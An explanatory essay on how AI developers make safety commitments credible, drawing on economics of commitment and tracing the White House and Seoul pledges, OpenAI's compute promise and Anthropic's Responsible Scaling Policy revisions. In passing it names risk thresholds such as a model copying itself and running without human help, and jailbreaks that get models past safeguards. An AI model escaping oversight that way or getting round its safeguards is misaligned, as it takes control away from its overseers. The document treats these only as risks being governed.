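# How AI developers bind themselves to safety policies, and how those policies get changed

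## What makes a promise credible, and what it means to amend one

In a safety policy, or frontier safety framework, an AI developer publishes how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. An example of a severe risk is a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or break into critical computer networks by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable Preparedness Framework. The commitments in these policies tend to be conditional. If the developer's tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer promises to add safeguards, delay the model or stop work until the safeguards are good enough.

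A company that writes a safety policy can usually change it, as Anthropic did when it removed a commitment to pause from its own. Publishing a policy is easy, but following it may be very hard later, when a model is finished, a rival is about to release a similar one and the test results are bad. Whether anyone should rely on the policy depends on what the company will do then. Economists and political scientists studied this kind of problem decades before AI developers faced it. In their terms, a safety policy would have to be a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to expect the promisor to keep even when doing so has become hard.

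### Why a sound plan comes apart

The standard statement of the problem comes from macroeconomics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) asked what happens when a government always chooses the policy that is best in the current circumstances. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society is best off with no houses there, but once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. If the government announced that it would never build levees and people believed it, nobody would move in. But people can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build them, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents pose the same problem. The prospect of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it.

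The formal version has two periods. What people do in the first depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, those decisions have been made, and a government that optimises from that point takes them as fixed. It therefore ignores how people's expectations of its second-period policy affected their first-period behaviour. Kydland and Prescott show that this omission is harmless only if expectations did not influence what people did earlier, or if what they did earlier does not affect welfare. Otherwise, choosing the best policy at every step gives a worse overall result than a rule fixed in advance. In their inflation example, the government ends up with too much inflation and with unemployment no lower than it would have been under stable prices. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it was among the contributions for which the two shared the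 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

This problem can arise even when everyone means well. Stokey (2003) observed in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the surprise was finding it even among households with identical tastes, since nobody is surprised when citizens complain about a greedy despot or when people with conflicting goals disagree. Kydland and Prescott found it hard to fault the policymaker, who takes the whole future into account and still goes wrong. A developer that drops a promised delay may likewise be reasoning carefully and sincerely from its current position, so its managers' good character only partly answers the worry.

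The second part of the analogy is that somebody acted on the promise. Legislators may have held off from writing a statute, and engineers may have taken jobs at the company because of its policy. By the time the company reconsiders, they have already made those decisions. The patent is a better comparison here than the flood plain, because the inventor has already done the work and loses when the government changes its mind, while the people who built houses gain.

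### Giving up options and posting hostages

One way to make a promise credible is to limit one's own freedom to break it later. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic treatment. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because both of them know he would pay more. The buyer can make the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price plus the forfeit would exceed what the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse, provided the seller can see that he has done it.

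Schelling then pointed out the flaw in his own device. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party has every reason to accept, since he collects nothing if the sale falls through or goes through at $16,000. Most such contracts, Schelling wrote, "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". The forfeit is money that would pass from one person to another, so if everyone concerned can negotiate together, they can agree to cancel it and reopen the old range of bargains. The commitment is firm only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has his own reason to refuse. Bets with a large number of people would also work, because rounding them all up would cost too much. This is probably the most useful passage in the essay for AI developers, since many of the devices they have tried hand some power to a third party.

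Most of Schelling's essay concerns threats and hard bargaining. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how firms contract with one another, examined cases in which both sides want the promise to hold. Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that promises in support of exchange were arguably more fundamental than threats, and proposed making them believable with hostages, meaning anything of value that the promisor would lose by backing out. He reworked the argument with a small model in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985).

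This example uses Williamson's equations with invented numbers. A supplier must spend $10 on equipment that is useful for only one customer, then another $30 to make the product if the order goes ahead. When delivery is due, the product may be worth anything from nothing to $100 to the customer, with every value equally likely, and the customer may cancel. If cancelling is free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, because the customer buys half the time and a $20 margin on half the orders just covers the equipment. If the customer instead posts $10 that the supplier keeps on cancellation, the supplier can break even at a price of $40. The customer then buys exactly when the product is worth more than the $30 it costs to make, and is better off by an average of $2 per order. The customer gains by voluntarily posting the $10 because the supplier no longer charges for the risk of being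 left with useless equipment.

Whoever holds a hostage may try to profit from it. The supplier might provoke a cancellation to keep the money, or exaggerate what the equipment cost. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one away as a pledge of good faith. He is better off sending the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. The ideal pledge of this kind is precious to the giver and worthless to the holder. Such a pledge deters well, but it would not pay for the supplier's equipment. A company's reputation is close to this ideal. The developer loses it by going back on its word, and nobody else gains it, though a rival may pick up some customers. Schelling thought a pledge of reputation was sometimes the only means of commitment available, provided the audience could see both the original position and the final outcome.

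These remedies work on different parts of the problem, and a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, which North reports in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, helps to sort them. A promise is credible in the motivational sense if the promisor will still want to keep it when the time comes, and in the imperative sense if the promisor will have no choice. Ulysses tied to the mast is the usual example of the imperative kind. A forfeitable bond is harder to classify because it leaves the promisor a choice but changes what the promisor wants.

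Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, denies that the motivational kind of commitment is commitment at all. On his account, to commit is to remove some of one's options or attach penalties to them, and someone who already wants to carry out the plan has no need to do either. The disagreement is partly about words, but his distinction is useful in practice. A developer may follow its safety policy for years without the policy ever requiring anything it would not have done anyway. That record is some evidence of the company's preferences but very weak evidence of what it will do when those preferences conflict with the policy, and only the latter concerns commitment.

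### Why promises need exits, and what the exits cost

The objection to a promise that a developer can never change is that nobody can write one well enough. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) starts from the observation that people drawing up a contract often cannot specify every contingency that matters. In particular, they may be unable to describe future circumstances precisely enough for a court to establish afterwards which of them occurred. Economists call such a contract incomplete.

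Safety policies are unusually incomplete because developers have to name dangerous abilities that no model yet has, choose tests for them, and say what safeguards would be enough. A test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, an unlisted danger may appear, or a cheap safeguard may make a promised delay pointless. If nobody could change the policy, the developer would have to keep running the useless test and wait out the pointless delay. Some power to amend is therefore clearly desirable, and a developer that never changed its policy in a field moving this fast would also be a cause for concern.

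The power to amend a policy also weakens the promise, because a company can use the policy's own rules to remove a commitment instead of breaching it. A company that deletes a promised delay on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday has complied with its policy on both days. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's work on seventeenth-century England to make the same point, that rules a sovereign can readily revise have very different effects from the same rules when the sovereign cannot revise them. A reader who compares two safety policies by their wording alone may miss the larger difference, which is how easily each developer can amend its policy.

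Changing an ordinary contract requires both parties' agreement, but even that gives limited protection. Moore and Hart considered whether the parties could fill the gaps in advance by including a procedure for revision in the contract. They concluded that the procedure can take only a restricted range of forms, because the parties can always agree to tear up the contract and negotiate another. A safety policy that a company has simply published lacks even this limited protection, because the company can change it without anyone else's agreement.

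One response is to make the promise easier to adopt than to change. Sánchez-Cuenca gives constitutions as the main example, since a simple majority can sometimes pass one that only a much larger majority can amend. A promise that is as easy to change as to adopt can fail, as the American balanced-budget law of 1985 did. It provided for automatic spending cuts that were supposed to eliminate the deficit by 1991. Congress loosened the schedule in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990, by the same procedure it had used to pass it, and the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. A high bar to amendment may not protect a promise either if somebody can lower the bar first. Article 79 of the German constitution prohibits amending certain other articles, but Sánchez-Cuenca notes that Article 79 itself can be amended. A safety policy under which only the board may approve changes has the same gap if management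 can rewrite the clause that requires board approval.

Timing makes this worse. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the Sirens. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whose argument Sánchez-Cuenca discusses, objected that governments are rarely in that position. They are usually already under pressure when they commit themselves, and the pressures that push them towards bad decisions will also push them towards bad commitments. A developer writing its first safety policy, with the dangerous model still some years off, may be about as close to Ulysses's position as anyone gets. The amendments come later, when the pressure has arrived. An amendment made then may still be an honest correction, because the company learns most about the risk in the same months that the promise becomes hard to keep. But this means that honest corrections and retreats will tend to come at the same time, with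 similar explanations. Schelling noticed that a negotiator who gives way needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side can accept. An amendment with published reasons supplies one, and so reduces the damage to reputation that was supposed to deter the company from breaking its promise.

A developer can also include an escape clause from the start that frees it from the promise under stated conditions, for example if a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards. This is more candid than deleting the promise later, and readers can take the clause into account from the beginning, though they will also give the promise less weight because of it.

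### One promise under four arrangements

An invented example shows how much depends on who can release a developer from its promise. A developer has promised to hold back a new model until a certain safeguard is ready. The delay will cost it $600m. Dropping the promise will damage its reputation and cost it $200m in lost customers and staff. Everyone involved knows these figures, and if dropping the promise requires someone else's consent, a court will stop the developer from doing so without it.

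(a) Suppose first that the developer alone can amend the promise. Keeping it means a delay that costs $600m, and dropping it costs $200m in lost reputation, so the developer drops it and is $400m better off. The reputational loss would have been enough to make it keep the promise if the delay had cost less than $200m.

(b) Now suppose a lender has a consent right, so the developer cannot change the promise unless the lender agrees. The lender would lose $50m if the developer dropped the delay, perhaps because an accident would endanger the loan, but it can sell a waiver. The developer would pay up to $400m for one, and the lender would accept anything over $50m. If they split the difference, the price is $225m. The developer can then drop the delay for a total of $425m, still well short of $600m. This is Schelling's house buyer again, except that the bargaining is now with the lender. Borrowers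 and lenders often renegotiate their terms in ordinary corporate lending, too.

The lender's veto strengthens the promise by exactly the amount of the lender's own loss. The developer will now keep the promise if the delay costs up to $250m, up from $200m without the veto. The price of the lender's consent doesn't include the harm a dangerous model might do to everyone else, because none of the parties bargaining bears it. A costlier delay lets the lender charge more, but the lender has no reason to charge so much that the developer decides to keep its word. Bargaining could still break down and leave the delay in place by accident, for example if the lender overestimated what the delay was costing and held out for too much.

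(c) A trustee whom the developer cannot pay replaces the lender. The developer can no longer buy its way out, so the delay stands, whether it costs $600m or $6 billion, unless the trustee comes to think that dropping it is right. This is by far the most credible of the four arrangements. Delegation works as a commitment, Sánchez-Cuenca argues, only when the agent has different preferences or incentives from the principal and enough independence to act on them, but an agent with that much independence can also use it against the principal. A stubborn or badly informed trustee could insist on the delay after the reason for it had vanished, and the developer would lose $600m for nothing because it could not pay the trustee to drop the delay.

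(d) Finally, suppose the developer can replace the trustee at a cost of $100m, in legal fees and a fight with shareholders. A new and friendlier trustee then consents to dropping the promise. This brings the total cost of getting out to $300m, and the developer still saves $300m. The dispute is now about who holds the trusteeship, rather than whether to keep the delay. It may not even be visible, because a trustee who expects to be replaced may prefer to consent and stay in office. Outsiders would then see an independent trustee approving an amendment, much as they might have seen in (c) if the amendment had been a good one.

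| Who controls the exit (invented figures) | Cost to the developer of getting out | Result when the delay costs $600m | Delay cost above which the promise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The developer alone | $200m | Developer drops the promise | $200m |
| (b) A lender who can sell a waiver | $250m to $600m, depending on the bargain | Developer pays the lender and drops the promise | $250m |
| (c) A trustee whom the developer cannot pay or replace | No price is enough | Delay stands unless the trustee is persuaded | None |
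| (d) A trustee whom the developer can replace for $100m | $300m | Developer replaces or pressures the trustee and drops the promise | $300m |

The difference between (c) and (d) is a matter of degree, and it depends on time as well as money. When the US Congress handed part of its power over tariffs to the president in 1934, a Democratic congressman assured the House that it could always take the power back. Sánchez-Cuenca comments that the congressman overlooked the fact that, for a while at least, the president really did have the power. If replacing the trustee takes a year and the promised delay lasts six months, the trustee in (d) works as well as the one in (c). Schelling gives a similar example of a buyer's agent who may not pay more than $16,000 and whose directors cannot meet again for several months.

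The example also assumes a court that can enforce the promise and an audience that hears when it is changed, and real cases often lack these. Schelling remarked that corporations have a right to sue and also a "right" to be sued. They need the second because nobody would lend to a company without it. It is far from obvious that a company gives anyone the right to sue by putting a safety policy on its website, and without that right, someone whose consent the policy requires can only ask the company to honor it. The $200m depends on customers and staff hearing about the change, and it restrains the developer only if the developer expects them to. If they learn of the change a year after the release, they can still punish the company, but it is too late to delay the release.

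Four questions apply to any pledge, charter, trust or contract that a developer says binds it. Who can change the commitment, including the clause on how to change it? Who else must agree, and can the developer pay or replace them? Who can sue if the developer goes ahead without their agreement? Who finds out, and do they find out before or after the model is released?

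## Pledges made to governments: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

The weakest way for a developer to bind itself is to make a public pledge that would damage only its reputation if broken. Most large AI developers have made two sets of such pledges to governments.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team new models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour) and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. None of the commitments requires a company to hold back a model, whatever the tests find.

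Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether that threshold stayed at its July 2023 level or rose with each new release. If it rose, those commitments would never have applied to a company whose models always trailed the leader's slightly. For the September signatories, the threshold was their own most advanced model. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no procedure for changing a commitment, names nobody to judge whether a company has kept one, and sets no penalty for breaking one.

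The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy of the terms, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

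The Seoul text contains something close to an amendment rule. The companies' approaches "may evolve", and the companies commit to publishing any updates with their reasons. But each company writes its own thresholds and can change its approach without anyone else's agreement. A company could therefore raise a threshold that its new model was about to cross, explain why, and still comply. Like the White House text, the Seoul text provides no enforcer.

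### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the text, and gave each company one point or none on each. One indicator is whether the company limits access to its weights to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole group settled the rest.

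Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges. The companies had promised, for instance, to work on "protecting children". Meta got that point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that undermined the pledge.

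The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

| White House commitment | Average score in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report models' abilities, limits and proper uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
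| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% (23% in the detailed results) |

The top row overstates how well the companies did. Fourteen got full marks for labelling, many because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average drops to about 47%. The bottom row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero for securing model weights, which gives the 17% average, but its detailed results give Palantir full marks.

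A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that the weights are badly protected, but much better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether they are. That is itself a problem for a promise that relies on reputation.

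High scores are also hard to interpret, because the study can't separate the effect of a pledge from what a company wanted to do anyway. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards regardless. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute this gap to the July group's business practices already fitting the pledges better. If they are right, much of the gap reflects what the companies already wanted to do.

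### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it set a deadline for companies to produce a document. In August 2024, METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared three published policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 it could compare twelve, including a draft from xAI (METR, 2025). Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and the other two from Magic and Nvidia.

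METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six of the remaining eight signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

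A policy published on time could still omit something the company had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's policy had neither, even though the most demanding commitment the company had signed was to stop in the extreme case.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These numbers look dreadful, but the authors chose a deliberately aspirational standard, and aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. They also graded only the documents, so a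 company with good habits and a thin policy would do badly. (The group behind the study, SaferAI, had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The paper discloses this.)

Comparing the companies with one another avoids most of the trouble with the standard. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so missing science can't explain a good part of the shortfall. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them. The best existing provisions would have earned 75% there, while the median was 20%. Governance rules make a promise harder to drop, and companies already know how to write them. Most policies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development.

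Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final policy, published in August, omitted them. The draft wasn't binding, and xAI may have had technical reasons for the change. But without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI was correcting the policy or weakening it, and the Seoul signatories had promised explanations.

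### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, the month of the White House pledges, OpenAI also made a much more precise promise to the public. It announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and said that over the next four years it would dedicate to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

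Even this promise was less precise than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team was then due 20 units by July 2027, but OpenAI could have delivered five a year or nearly all of them in the last year. In May 2024 OpenAI could have said it still had three years to deliver, although dissolving the team made that hard to believe. OpenAI published neither the total nor the team's share, so only insiders could calculate the percentage.

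OpenAI did better on its vaguer pledge to the White House. The companies had promised to work on "advancing AI safety research", and Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for this, counting evidence up to seven months after it had dissolved the team. They were probably right, since OpenAI went on doing safety research. But a company can cut such research severely and still be advancing it. Staff and the press can more easily hold a company to a specific figure, such as the promised 20%.

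### Embarrassment, staff and later law

The argument for voluntary pledges is that they constrain developers even when no one enforces them. Breaking a pledge in public is embarrassing, employees who joined because of it may protest or leave, and legislators can later turn the pledge into law.

The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that the prospect of embarrassment influences companies. Seven of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published a policy or a draft of one around the time it fell, and it is unlikely that all seven would have done so that winter without it. Public grading may also have some effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Five of the nine companies in the index answered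 the survey, which had drawn almost no interest at first. However, Tegmark has an obvious stake in saying the survey has an effect, and answering it takes little effort.

Companies seem to be more reliably embarrassed into publishing documents than into keeping promises that require sacrifice. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The institute campaigns on AI risk and its reviewers largely share its concerns, but it also gave those four companies its four highest grades, so it was not simply criticizing companies it disliked. The four presumably care more about their reputation for safety than most of their rivals do, but that did not stop them from weakening or dropping their pledges.

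It works even less well on a company that rejects the audience's standards. Mistral came last in the index, but did not seem embarrassed. It told Axios that the index penalised companies that release their models' weights openly, as Mistral does, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe was a risk. Mistral had also never published a pause commitment, so nobody could accuse it of abandoning one, which gives other companies a reason not to publish one either.

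Staff have information that outsiders lack. The main evidence about the 20% pledge came from people who had worked on or near the team, and without them the shortfall might never have become public. But it became public only after the team was dissolved. The strongest protest its leaders could make was to leave, which removed the people most likely to keep asking for the chips. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the dissolution triggered no accountability mechanism. No outside body could require OpenAI to explain itself or impose a consequence.

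Later law has the best record of the three, since California and the European Union have both built rules around published safety policies. The White House presented its list from the start as a first step towards binding obligations. But a company that expects to be liable for departing from its policy has a reason to keep the policy vague, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create legal exposure. A legislature can also take up a promise only if a company has published it and left it in place.

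### How a pledge lapses

A promise has to be renegotiated only if the other party still wants it kept. Schelling's house buyer had to pay the third party to release him, but a company that has made a pledge to a government may not need a release, because the government can lose interest or leave office.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues observe that the voluntary commitments "were not undone". On paper they continue until regulations cover substantially the same issues. But nobody has the job of deciding whether a state law such as California's counts, and the administration that had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities has left office. A company that has stopped sharing information about risks doesn't have to announce it, and a reader of its website would see no difference.

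Britain's Conservative government co-hosted the Seoul summit and lost office within two months. While in office, it had not pressed the companies very hard in public. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but three of them had reportedly not done so by late April 2024. When a reporter asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

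The Seoul deadline fell at the Paris summit. Rost records that neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's closing statement. The update log on the official page for the pledges, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has two entries, one for its publication and one from 7 February 2025 for the new signatories. Private groups kept count of who had delivered. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, announced nine days after the summit opened that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet every part of the promise.

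It is also easier for a company to neglect a commitment than to amend it. When a developer rewrites a published policy, critics can compare the two versions and ask for reasons. But if it stops doing something it promised a government, there may be no new document to compare and no date on which the promise ended.

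## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish a safety policy of this kind. For nearly two and a half years, the policy included a promise to stop training a model, or hold it back, if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and removed the promise, which had not yet required it to pause for any model. Even Anthropic's critics accept that the company's own rules allowed the change.

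### The promise of September 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) set out a scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Conditional promises like this are now called if-then commitments.

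Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were late, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

The testing procedure left a margin for error. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months regardless. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the test should trigger at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again by 396, well short of 600.

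If a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write a new test, update the policy and resume training. So even the original procedure allowed the policy to be amended just when a pause would have begun to hurt the company.

The first version was much stricter about using rivals as a reason to go ahead. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the policy and suggested a fairly broad escape clause, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The clause let a developer keep scaling if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its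 own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic instead described only one situation in which it might substantially loosen the policy, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It said it would consult governments first. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic also ruled out comparisons with competitors, writing that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

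In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its own policy.

### Smaller amendments in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024 and listed the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. According to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), the latest round of tests had finished three days late. The company had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin.

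The new version relaxed the rule in three of these four cases. It extended the three-month interval to six months, no longer required Anthropic to specify its tests in advance, and removed the sixfold margin. The company said it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Its reasons were sensible enough, since a rushed test may be worse than a late one, and it had disclosed the failures voluntarily. But the episode shows that a company can respond to a breach by changing the rule it broke.

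Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but its escape clause had become much wider. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The clause no longer required an emergency. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate. In version 2.2 the clause is a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes, where a casual reader could easily miss it.

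In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its original promise to define the warning signs for each safety level before training models at the level below. That promise was meant to ensure that it would know how to recognize ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall into distinct levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The update also added a more advanced threshold for weapons but left the safeguards for it to a later version.

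The change closest to a deadline came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which was supposed to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. The previous version had excluded from those attackers only highly sophisticated insiders who were working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders, and defined them as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The company would still have to guard against staff without such access. All its models were at ASL-2 on that date, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time before the end of the month.

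Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision. It said the main danger at ASL-3 was that large numbers of amateurs would get help with weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. That is plausible, but Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at the time, later wrote that people had disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to protect against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He thought that level of protection was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the less demanding standard even without one of the main security measures it had built for the purpose. Days before Anthropic had to comply, the amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the standard it could meet.

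Even so, the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although it had no proof that the risk was high. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for weapons questions better than they would have without the policy. Meeting the ASL-3 standard meant running extra filters on a live product, handling customers who were blocked by mistake and getting busy teams with other priorities to cooperate. Anthropic says this burden was reasonable, but the next levels looked far more demanding.

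### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons for version 3.0 when announcing it. First, the thresholds for dangerous capabilities had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies had been ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US government had come to put competitiveness first. Third, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

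To illustrate the last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". This example is weaker than it looks, because version 2.2 set a lower minimum for the most advanced research threshold. It required protection against theft by states, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, the level below. Anthropic had said only that it might need more protection than that.

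The company could also have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead it split the old commitments into two columns of a table. One column now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For its most advanced threshold, which covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research, version 3.0 lists protection against theft by states only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and better simulated attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic also kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them.

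Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if other developers did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic sets out the goals for its own safety work in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its progress openly and try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it cannot reach them. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching several "moonshot" research projects on security and completing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which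 was necessary because launching a research project does not in itself improve security.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, it must say so, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, but it does not have to withdraw the model. Readers therefore have to judge the quality of Anthropic's argument, whereas under the old policy they could ask whether the company had met a standard.

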